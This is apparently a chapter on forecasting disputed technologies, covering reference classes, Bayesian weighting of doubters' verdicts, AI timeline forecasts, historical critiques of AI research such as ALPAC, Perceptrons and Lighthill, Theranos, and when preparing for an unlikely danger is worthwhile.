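The traders who pushed up the P versus NP price had to decide within days how much one proof should change their minds. Anyone who hears a doubter and an enthusiast disagree about a technology faces a similar decision. Forecasters have worked out steps that help, and most need only simple arithmetic, though no formula settles the matter.

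### Turning "cannot" into a forecast

It helps to ask first which of the five meanings of "cannot" the doubter intends. Someone who says that AI cannot do a doctor's job may mean that no machine ever could, that no known method would work, that it will not happen by 2030, that hospitals would lose money on it, or that hospitals should not allow it. A trial of a diagnostic program is evidence about whether known methods work, but not about what the program would cost or whether it should decide who gets treatment.

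If the doubter is making a forecast, the two sides should agree on a date and a test. Both can put a probability on "By the end of 2030, AI will treat at least a million patients a year without a doctor approving each decision", and they may find they hardly disagree. The argument over Hinton's prediction about radiologists would have been much shorter if he had said in 2016 that he was talking only about reading images.

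### Choosing a reference class

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a school textbook in Israel. The members guessed that they would need about two more years. Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. He replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

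Such cases gave Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky the idea behind reference-class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past cases, looks at how they turned out, and only then adjusts for the details of the new one. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later applied this to transport. He and his colleagues found that railways had cost on average 45% more than planned, so a forecaster given a $1 billion estimate for a new line should start from $1.45 billion.

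Forecasting from similar past cases works well for railways because there are many of them and they have a lot in common. With a new technology, people can reasonably disagree about which past cases are similar. Three classes of past cases lead to very different forecasts of whether AI will match the best human experts in every field by the end of 2030.

| Reference class | What happened | Chance it suggests |
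|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of AI at or near human level | Seven from Simon, Minsky, Good and Musk failed | About 11% |
| Tests on which AI at first did badly | AI reached human level on nearly all of them, and faster each time | Close to 100% |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy | Steam took decades to raise productivity | Close to 0% for the economic effect, no answer on ability |

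The 11% comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases before dividing the first by the second. With no successes in seven cases, this gives 1 ÷ 9. But four of the seven forecasts were Good's, and counting them as one raises the result to 1 ÷ 6, or 17%.

The evidence on tests comes partly from a 2025 lecture at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*. AI took until 2015 to reach human level on a test from 1998, and much less time on later ones. But researchers prefer tests they can mark quickly, and much of what experts do is hard to mark. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine.

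When reference classes give such different answers, the base rate leaves most of the question open, and a forecaster who quotes only one class has more or less chosen the answer in advance. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely about which class to use, because the two sides disagree more about the history of technology than about the machines. That was a fair description in January 2025, but there is now much more evidence about the machines themselves.

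### Extending the trend and allowing for bottlenecks

If somebody has measured a quantity for years, extending its trend is usually a good first forecast. The speaker at MIT did this with METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. That length was doubling about every seven months, so he expected AI to have an even chance of completing a full day's work in early 2027, and a higher success rate perhaps in 2028.

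The second of those dates already looks too late, if it refers to METR's 80% measure. METR's figure for May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings, or ten months at the old pace, which would be early 2027. But the speaker described these tasks as "intellectual labor" in general, and the measurements cover only software.

To support a forecast, a trend also needs a cause that will last. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal mining in 1904 and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, but coal mining did not keep doubling.

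A bottleneck is a reason to expect a trend to slow, and in 2025 many forecasters thought they had found some. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI in its podcast, explained that more than two-thirds of the gain from the new "reasoning" models came from running them for longer on each question. Companies could go from almost no time to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred. Over the year, forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033.

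The argument about chips was sensible, yet progress sped up in 2026. 80,000 Hours had itself pointed out the argument's weakness, which is that although each method of improving models eventually gives diminishing returns, the companies have so far always found another. A forecast that allows for a bottleneck should therefore also allow for the people companies pay to get round it.

Sometimes a forecaster can estimate how much a bottleneck slows progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI help that speedup would take. She is at METR but did not work on the study.

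- Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the old progress and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
- Better algorithms need researchers' work and computers for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computers is fixed, progress grows with the square root of the work, so three times the progress takes nine times the work.
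- Easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI must now multiply researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

On these assumptions, a tenfold gain in work yields only a twofold gain in progress because computers are in short supply. The shortage slows the acceleration a great deal but doesn't stop it. If we ignore the fact that easy ideas run out, the same formula gives about a 5.5-fold gain in progress for a hundredfold gain in work.

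### What a doubter's "no" is worth

After these steps the forecaster has a probability. How far a doubter's opinion should change it depends on how often the doubter predicts failure for technologies that later succeed, compared with those that fail. The numbers in this example are invented.

Out of 1,000 projects, 300 will succeed. One doubter says no to 95% of the failures and 60% of the successes. A second doubter says no to only 40% of the failures and 5% of the successes.

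| | Says no to failures | Says no to successes | Chance of success after a "no" | Chance of success otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual doubter | 665 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 21% | 77% |
| Selective doubter | 280 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 5% | 40% |

The habitual doubter says no to 845 projects, and 180 of them succeed, so this doubter's "no" lowers the chance of success only from 30% to 21%. Bayes' rule gives the same result when the starting odds of 30 to 70 are multiplied by 60 ÷ 95, because the doubter says no to 60% of the projects that succeed and 95% of those that fail.

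A habitual doubter's "no" is right 79% of the time, but 70% of all the projects fail, so it adds little information. A selective doubter's "no" is much more informative, because it lowers the chance of success from 30% to 5%. A habitual doubter's "yes" raises that chance from 30% to 77%, which people can miss if they have learned to ignore habitual doubters.

The same arithmetic applies to enthusiasts. If an enthusiast says yes to 95% of the successes and 80% of the failures, a "yes" raises the chance of success only from 30% to 34%.

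A second habitual doubter who reached the same verdict independently would lower the chance again, from 21% to about 15%, but it would stay at 21% if the second doubter's verdict simply came from reading the first one's article.

Few people record their forecasts, so almost nobody's real rates are known well enough to put into the formula. It still helps to ask a doubter for a few things they expected to work, and an enthusiast for a few they expected to fail. A reason is usually more useful than a bare verdict. For example, the record of someone who says a perpetual motion wheel cannot work hardly matters once a reader has checked their argument.

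### Averaging forecasts and updating them

If a doubter says 20% and an enthusiast says 60%, and neither clearly has the better record, their average of 40% is a good choice. Its Brier score is always lower, and so better, than the average of their two scores. If the event happens, the two get 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, while a forecast of 40% gets 0.36. If it does not happen, their scores average 0.20, while the 40% forecast gets 0.16. The improvement is 0.04 in both cases, which is the square of half the gap between the forecasts.

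The average of a doubter's forecast and an enthusiast's is not necessarily more accurate than the better forecaster's own, and a reader who knows which forecaster is better should listen to that person. Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes. Ten forecasters who all rely on the same METR graph will share any error in it.

Both doubters and enthusiasts are tempted to explain away results that contradict their forecasts. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists said they would take warnings about AI seriously once it was solving Millennium Prize problems. He complains that some people now call this unsurprising and name a new milestone, which he expects them to abandon too. Enthusiasts do much the same when they push back a predicted date by a year every year.

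One remedy is to decide in advance what each result would mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 30% chance of succeeding and a 25% chance of passing some test next year, and would raise the first figure to 60% if it passed. The forecast must then fall to 20% if the technology fails the test, because 25% of 60 plus 75% of 20 is 30. Someone who would raise the forecast after a pass but leave it at 30% after a failure is counting only the good news.

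Good forecasters also change their minds when they find a mistake in their own reasoning. The *AI 2027* forecasters realised that their first model did not account for improvements becoming harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours, correcting this moved their predicted dates one to two years later.

### Capability, date and economic effect

Many arguments about AI last longer than they need to because one person is talking about what machines can do and the other about what they will do to the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case for keeping the two questions separate. Its authors, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to be as important as electricity but think its full effects will take decades.

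*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of new methods, their development into products, and people's adoption of those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Narayanan's slides on it use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps. The full effect would come when people routinely had software made to suit them.

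Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for safety slows this process wherever mistakes can do serious harm. For instance, a program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each improvement depended on careful driving on real roads. Organisations also have to change. The IMF notes that factories had to rearrange their production lines before they benefited from electricity.

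In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Labour productivity rose by an estimated 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. Better models would not have raised the total much without wider use. Even if AI made 5% of all work ten times as fast, the economy would produce only 4.7% more in the same time.

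The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. This is good evidence against the claim that people are slow to try AI, but weaker evidence that AI raises productivity, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may see no more patients than before.

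The reply's argument about the AI companies is stronger. They are skilled users who face few regulations, and if AI speeds up their research, it can improve quickly even if hospitals adopt it slowly. Evidence from 2026 supports this. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research work by August, up from under 1% in February. So AI appears to have raised productivity greatly in a few companies, while overall economic growth has hardly changed.

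The two sides also disagree about whether AI must be widely used before it can improve further. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, raises the possibility that an AI trained to be superb at programming would pick up general skills and then need little experience of other work. Evidence from 2025 counts against this. 80,000 Hours reports that models trained to reason about mathematics and code did not become good at booking a flight or organising an event, and companies had to train them separately for such tasks.

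Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed their claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Ten months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The change is reasonable, but it means that rapid self-improvement would no longer show that the forecast was wrong.

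*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate things to forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030. If it can, they see a 50% chance that most firms will have reorganised around it by 2035, and if that happens, a 60% chance that economic growth will clearly rise. The chance of all three is only 15%, so the same person can sound like an enthusiast when asked about capability and a doubter when asked about growth.

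### Whether AI progress is inevitable

Some enthusiasts call advanced AI inevitable, which is a forecast of 100%. If that forecast is wrong, it gets the same infinite penalty under the log score as a forecast of "impossible" for something that happens.

Fisher and Severini trace the claim to the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was certain, even though nobody could yet predict how it would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful, arguing that machines would probably take humanity beyond its present condition, but only if technology kept developing as it had and superintelligence proved possible.

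Technology keeps developing only while people pay for it. 80,000 Hours expects that by about 2032 AI will use so much of the world's supply of chips, electricity and technical staff that it can no longer grow quickly by taking them from other industries. Training a single new model might by then cost $1 trillion or more, and investors could refuse to fund it. Governments and customers can also turn down technology that works, such as supersonic passenger flight, which no airline has offered since Concorde stopped flying in 2003.

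Belief in inevitability can also help to bring about what it predicts. If every company thinks that somebody will build superintelligence, Fisher and Severini argue, each has a reason to get there first. People who hold this belief can then point to the race as evidence for it, although the race depends on what companies and governments choose to do. Some of those who expect the fastest progress agree about this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that "We could stop the labs". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.)

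These arguments are good reasons not to be certain, but much weaker reasons to think the chance is low. People could have stopped building computers at any time since 1945, but a forecaster who expected them to stop would have done badly.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper also held that no scientist or calculating machine can predict their own future results by scientific methods, because they would get the answer only after the event.

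That argument applies better to the content of a discovery than to its date. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners did not know the sequence of human DNA, but they forecast that they would have it by 2005, and they finished in 2003. They could forecast the date because they knew roughly what the work involved and how fast the machines were improving. Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under given conditions.

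His argument also applies to doubters. Someone who says nobody will ever find a way to make AI learn as efficiently as a child is predicting future knowledge, just as Vinge was. So both sides have reason to give less extreme probabilities, especially when a forecast depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Two forecasts from November 2026 show how the method works on an unresolved question. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation.

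Neither man says anything is impossible, and their dates are for different milestones. Full automation is harder than matching experts because it also requires building robots and putting the systems to work. Erdil also told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he saw about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. If his estimate rises steadily from there to 50% in 2040, it is about 25% at the end of 2030, and probably somewhat higher for ability alone. Patel gives no probability, but "expect" implies more than 50%. Their disagreement is therefore closer to a factor of two in probability than to a gap of ten years.

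Patel and Erdil use different reference classes. Patel's is mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem. He argues that AI research is similar because researchers can measure success, for example by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Once AI can do that research, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Erdil doubts that software can improve itself that much with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data, and thinks there is too little evidence so far.

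The trend favours Patel, but it is short and hard to measure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. At 1.1, a year of progress at the old rate takes eleven months, and at 2.9 it takes about four. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

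The main bottleneck may be work that nobody can mark automatically. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel answers a critic who argues that most of the difficulty in making AGI lies in choosing what to measure. Patel replies that past breakthroughs made in pursuit of narrow targets, such as translation, turned out to help with almost everything. That is true, but people chose those targets. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that when AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected their papers.

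Patel's forecast deserves more weight than one from somebody who has always been an enthusiast, because he has often said "not yet". In 2025 he observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the enthusiasts predicted, but more useful only as fast as the doubters predicted. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. But he changed his mind within three months, on news that everyone else in the field was also reading, so his forecast is hardly independent of theirs.

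In the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI better than any expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Taking his figure as 50% and averaging it with Erdil's 20% gives 35%. This is a rough figure from two people, but a reader with no strong reason to prefer either forecast could start there.

The next year or so should help readers choose between fast and slow forecasts of AI progress. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Suppose his view gives this a 55% chance, a slower view gives it 10% (an invented figure), and a reader trusts the two views equally. If it happens, the reader's confidence in Kokotajlo's view should rise from 50% to 85%. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall to 33%, which would weaken his view but fall far short of refuting it.

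Patel should move his date back if a repeat of METR's study finds that progress is no longer speeding up, or if AI still needs people to choose its research problems at the end of 2028. He also proposes measuring general intelligence by how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, so success would be consistent with both forecasts. Failure would surprise both men but weaken Patel's case more, since his date leaves much less time to fix the problem.

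Erdil should move his date earlier if Anthropic's progress goes from twice the old pace to four or five times while its supply of chips grows no faster than before, because that is the feedback he doubts. It would be further evidence if expert reviewers accepted research that AI had planned by itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reconsidering long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% in August was already about half that share, although "leading" a piece of work may mean less than automating it.

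## When a doubter should interrupt

After estimating how likely a technology is to work, a doubter still has to decide what to do. According to the saying, doubters should keep out of the way, but they can interrupt by disagreeing in public, refusing to pay for the work, or trying to stop others from doing it. People who blame doubters for holding back AI usually point to negative assessments published in 1966, 1969 and 1973, after which funding became scarce.

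### What the ALPAC report cut

In 1964 the American agencies that funded research on machine translation set up a committee to review it, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), is usually called the ALPAC report, after the committee's initials. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that most of the report is about whether the government needed machine translation at all.

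The committee found no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took 65 days or more. The system was slow mainly because people had to correct its output and prepare it for publication. Readers took about twice as long to read uncorrected machine output as a good human translation, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

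Some of the evidence supported that conclusion only weakly. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference, but the committee quoted at length from one who disliked it. The committee also remarked that the systems' output on ordinary scientific prose was less readable than sentences from a 1954 demonstration, but the 1954 program was designed to translate only a small set of sentences.

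American government funding then largely stopped for about twenty years. But Hutchins thinks people can exaggerate the committee's influence. Projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had already ended, and Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received no money since 1963. Wayne State carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. In his view the committee was right that the translations were poor, but wrong to consider only American officials and scientists reading Russian. Businesses elsewhere needed translations too, and research continued in Europe and Japan.

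More money would probably not have produced good machine translation in the 1970s, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more text and computing power than anyone had. IBM researchers built an influential statistical system around 1990, using the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. Pierce himself had asked for large-scale funding of research on computers and language, as distinct from translation, because small models had proved "seriously deceptive". The damage to the subject's reputation may have mattered more than the cuts. Hutchins recalls that for years interest in machine translation was "almost shameful", which must have put off people who would have had new ideas.

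### How researchers read *Perceptrons*

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book has a worse reputation than the ALPAC report, because neural network research, which it discouraged, later produced most of modern AI. But for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that the researchers on two of the three main early projects had given up before the book came out.

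Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers. Around 1965 it turned to adaptive filters, which later removed echoes from telephone lines. At about the same time, a group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute switched to programs that manipulate symbols and began building the robot Shakey. The group's leader, Charles Rosen, recalled that money was running out and that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". Specialists had discussed the limits of single-layer networks in print since at least 1961.

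So the book made it harder for anyone to start again, though it did not stop these groups. Olazaran argues that readers took results about one-layer networks as a verdict on all networks, although the results do not logically extend that far. Researchers who favoured symbolic programs already had the Defense Department's support and most of the computers. H. D. Block, a colleague of the perceptron's inventor Frank Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the abilities of more complex networks were still mostly unexplored, but few people paid attention. In 1974 Paul Werbos described backpropagation in a doctoral thesis, twelve years before it became famous. A larger community might well have picked it up sooner. A delay of up to a decade is therefore plausible, though the slow computers of the 1970s would have limited what anyone could do with the method.

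In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons* and that he had believed neural networks were wasting research money. He also noted that more than half of the book is about things perceptrons can do. He and Minsky had sometimes taken years to prove or refute a single hunch about these very simple machines, which left him with great respect for how hard it is to be sure what a computing system cannot do. Yet in the same essay he called the story of powerful new networks "seriously exaggerated", another hunch that has held up as badly as the one about extra layers.

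### How much the Lighthill report cost

By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It also knew that the senior researchers at Edinburgh, the main British centre, were quarrelling, according to Howe (2007) in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who specialised in fluid flow, for an outside opinion. The American AI pioneer McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill was also not entirely independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave him some initial direction, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

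Lighthill's survey appeared in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments from four other scientists. He approved of some work on automation and some on computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about a "bridge" between the two, which was mainly building robots, and he doubted that AI was a single field at all. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of ways to combine facts grows so fast as facts are added that a method that can handle a few blocks on a table fails on anything larger. He thought programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem.

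Lighthill also quoted letters from scientists who thought in 1972 that an all-purpose machine intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He suggested comparing earlier predictions with results before believing these. His doubts were justified, as neither happened by the predicted date.

People disagree about how much harm Lighthill did. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who had joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, remembers a drastic cut in funding across the world. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's archivist, likewise writes in the history *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. According to one history that Muehlhauser consulted, the government ended support at all but two universities. Howe, who ran the Edinburgh department for nearly twenty years, describes a decade-long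 loss of confidence, but he also lists his colleagues' achievements in that time, including a version of the programming language Prolog that influenced Japan's national computing project. When government money returned in 1983, the department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15.

The evidence for a worldwide collapse is thin. Membership of the AI group in the main American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to the historian Thomas Haigh. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the field grew steadily through the 1970s, and a sequel dates the real slump to the collapse of the expert-systems boom in the 1980s. Membership measures interest rather than funding, but it is unlikely to have nearly tripled in five years if the field had lost most of its money. American researchers did have trouble paying for basic research,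 and the Stanford pioneer Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, blames this partly on a law that made the Defense Department favour projects with a military purpose.

Lighthill's report probably delayed the growth of British AI by several years and had much less effect elsewhere. His description of the programs of 1972 was mostly fair. The council could have accepted it and still funded a few groups to look for a way round the combinatorial explosion.

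### Why the doubters were right to press at Theranos

Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told Elizabeth Holmes that her idea for a skin patch to diagnose and treat an infection could not work. Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos anyway in 2003, when she was nineteen, and later promised a machine that would run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and it was testing patients at pharmacies in Arizona and California.

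Fingertip blood is hard to test accurately. Squeezing the finger mixes the blood with fluid from the surrounding tissue and can burst red cells, which release potassium and make a healthy person's level look dangerously high. A laboratory also has to dilute the drop to run many tests on it, which may leave too little of a substance for the machine to measure reliably.

Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw Theranos's machines fail quality checks. They complained to their managers without result and later went to regulators. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that at the end of 2014 the company had been using its own machine for only about 15 of the more than 200 tests it sold, and ordinary commercial machines for the rest. Holmes replied on television that people who try to change things are called crazy, then fought, and then change the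 world, which gave no evidence of whether the machine worked.

Federal inspectors found problems at Theranos's California laboratory that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In 2016 the company threw out two years of results from its machine, and regulators revoked the laboratory's certificate. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Shultz and Cheung claimed that Holmes's machine was giving patients wrong results that week, and they had seen the failed checks. They did not claim that testing a drop of blood properly was impossible. Gardner's earlier doubts were sound, but they were no reason to forbid Holmes to try, because at that stage only Holmes and her willing investors had anything to lose. Patients who might take the wrong medicine because of a bad result had not agreed to any risk.

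### Disagreeing, declining to fund and stopping

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for letting doubters speak. If a silenced opinion is true, everyone else loses the chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, it may supply something the accepted view lacks. Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend what they believe forget the reasons for it. Newcomb was wrong about flight, but he was right to ask how the machine would land, because every builder needed an answer.

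Mill's argument gives the doubter a right to speak, but not to take up unlimited amounts of the builder's time. The saying has a point here, since an engineer who has to answer the same objection repeatedly will not build much. By publishing the objection once, with reasons, a doubter can do nearly all the good that Mill describes while interrupting few people.

Stopping someone needs a much stronger case. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, since the risk is his. By this standard, Theranos's patients were entitled at least to a warning, but the company was telling them the tests were accurate.

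Declining to fund work is a different case, because nobody has a right to other people's money. But when one or two agencies pay for nearly all the work in a field, their refusal comes close to stopping it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why such agencies should hesitate to refuse other approaches even when they have correctly identified the best one.

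Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers can each choose between two methods. If all ten work on the better method, they have a 60% chance of solving the problem. If only eight do, their chance is 58%, and the other two have an 18% chance with the worse method. If the methods succeed or fail independently, this split gives a 66% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.42 × 0.82). The community therefore does better when two of its members work on a method that everyone agrees will probably fail.

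Researchers who each pick the most promising method will all choose the same one, but Kitcher pointed out that ambition can spread them out. In the crowd of ten, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit (60% ÷ 10). A lone researcher on the other method, with a 10% chance of success, would get the credit about 7% of the time, even if the crowd finished first in half the cases where both methods worked. Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, argued in 2003 that the custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer suits this purpose well, because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

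Kitcher's argument does not justify funding everything. Two people working on perpetual motion would add nothing to the community's chances of success, and neither would work on a method that is bound to fail if the main one does. But the argument applies well to neural networks in 1969. A funder could have agreed with Minsky and Papert that symbolic programs were more promising and still funded two or three groups to work on training extra layers. In practice, a few individuals kept going through the 1970s with little support, and the field later built on their work.

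### When doubt becomes a reason not to prepare

A doubter can also do harm without interrupting anyone, by persuading people not to prepare. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues this in *Human Compatible* (2019), using the example of Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy. Within about a day, Szilard had worked out in principle how to release it. Russell concludes that betting against human ingenuity is unwise when the stakes are high. He compares AI researchers who say that human-level AI will never arrive to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first.

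The comparison is fair to anyone who is trying to build such a machine while denying that it is possible. The history supports it less well, because Russell picked a single famous failure. Nearly twelve years also passed before the first atomic bomb, so governments had more warning than the story of a single day suggests. However, less than seven of those years came after the discovery of fission.

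Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist, made a related argument in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He cites an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky explains that people don't want to look foolish by panicking alone. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He argued that no event before the arrival of AGI would serve as such an alarm, and that people who were waiting for one would wait too long.

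He also described asking a panel of eminent researchers for the *least* impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said that scores on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that need the same kind of everyday knowledge as Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Yudkowsky took the hesitation as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future had very little basis. The forecast was right about those two years, when scores stayed below 80%, but that was no reason to feel safe about the third, and by the end of 2019 a model had passed 90%.

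Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected in 2021 that people often act on gradual and disputed evidence without any single alarm, as many have on climate change. Later events also count partly against Yudkowsky. After ChatGPT came out, surveyed researchers brought their forecasts forward by more than a decade, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That made it much less embarrassing to worry in public, which is what he said an alarm does, although people still disagree about what to do.

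A more basic difficulty is that many imaginary dangers have no alarm either. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the lack of an alarm is not evidence that AGI is close. His essay is a good reply to somebody who says "I'll worry when everyone else does", but it gives no basis for deciding how much to spend on preparing.

### How likely a danger must be before preparing is worthwhile

Isidor Rabi gave a partial answer in 1939. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

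Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid, is greater than the cost of preparing. If preparing costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 50, it is worthwhile when the probability is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%.

| Chance of the event | Expected loss avoided | Gain from preparing, after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
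| 5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 9 |

A doubter who puts the chance at 5% will probably turn out to be right. But if they advise people not to prepare, the advice is bad, because it saves 1 and gives up an expected 2.5. The mistake is hard to notice, since 19 times out of 20 nothing happens and the doubter seems to have saved everybody money.

The doubter's exact probability matters a great deal, because "it won't happen" can mean 1% or 5%, and these fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Even the superforecasters' 2.3% for olympiad gold would have been just enough to justify preparing at these stakes. People who disagree about the probability can also agree about what to do. Erdil's 20% for AI better than any human expert is high enough for him, like Patel, to support any precaution against it that would avoid a loss more than five times its cost.

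The loss in this calculation is only the part that preparation would prevent. If the precautions work half the time, the 50 becomes 25 and the threshold rises to 4%. Waiting may be better if the same precautions will be just as cheap and effective next year and the event is very unlikely to happen before then. Precautions can also do harm that doesn't appear in the budget, for example if one country's preparations alarm another and start an arms race.

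The rule becomes unreliable when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. Nobody can tell by judgement whether the chance of a strange disaster is one in a million or one in a billion, but the difference changes the result of the calculation a thousandfold. Anyone could also demand unlimited money by describing a large enough catastrophe. The rule works best when the probability comes from a track record, a measured trend or an argument that other people can check.

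### "It should not be done"

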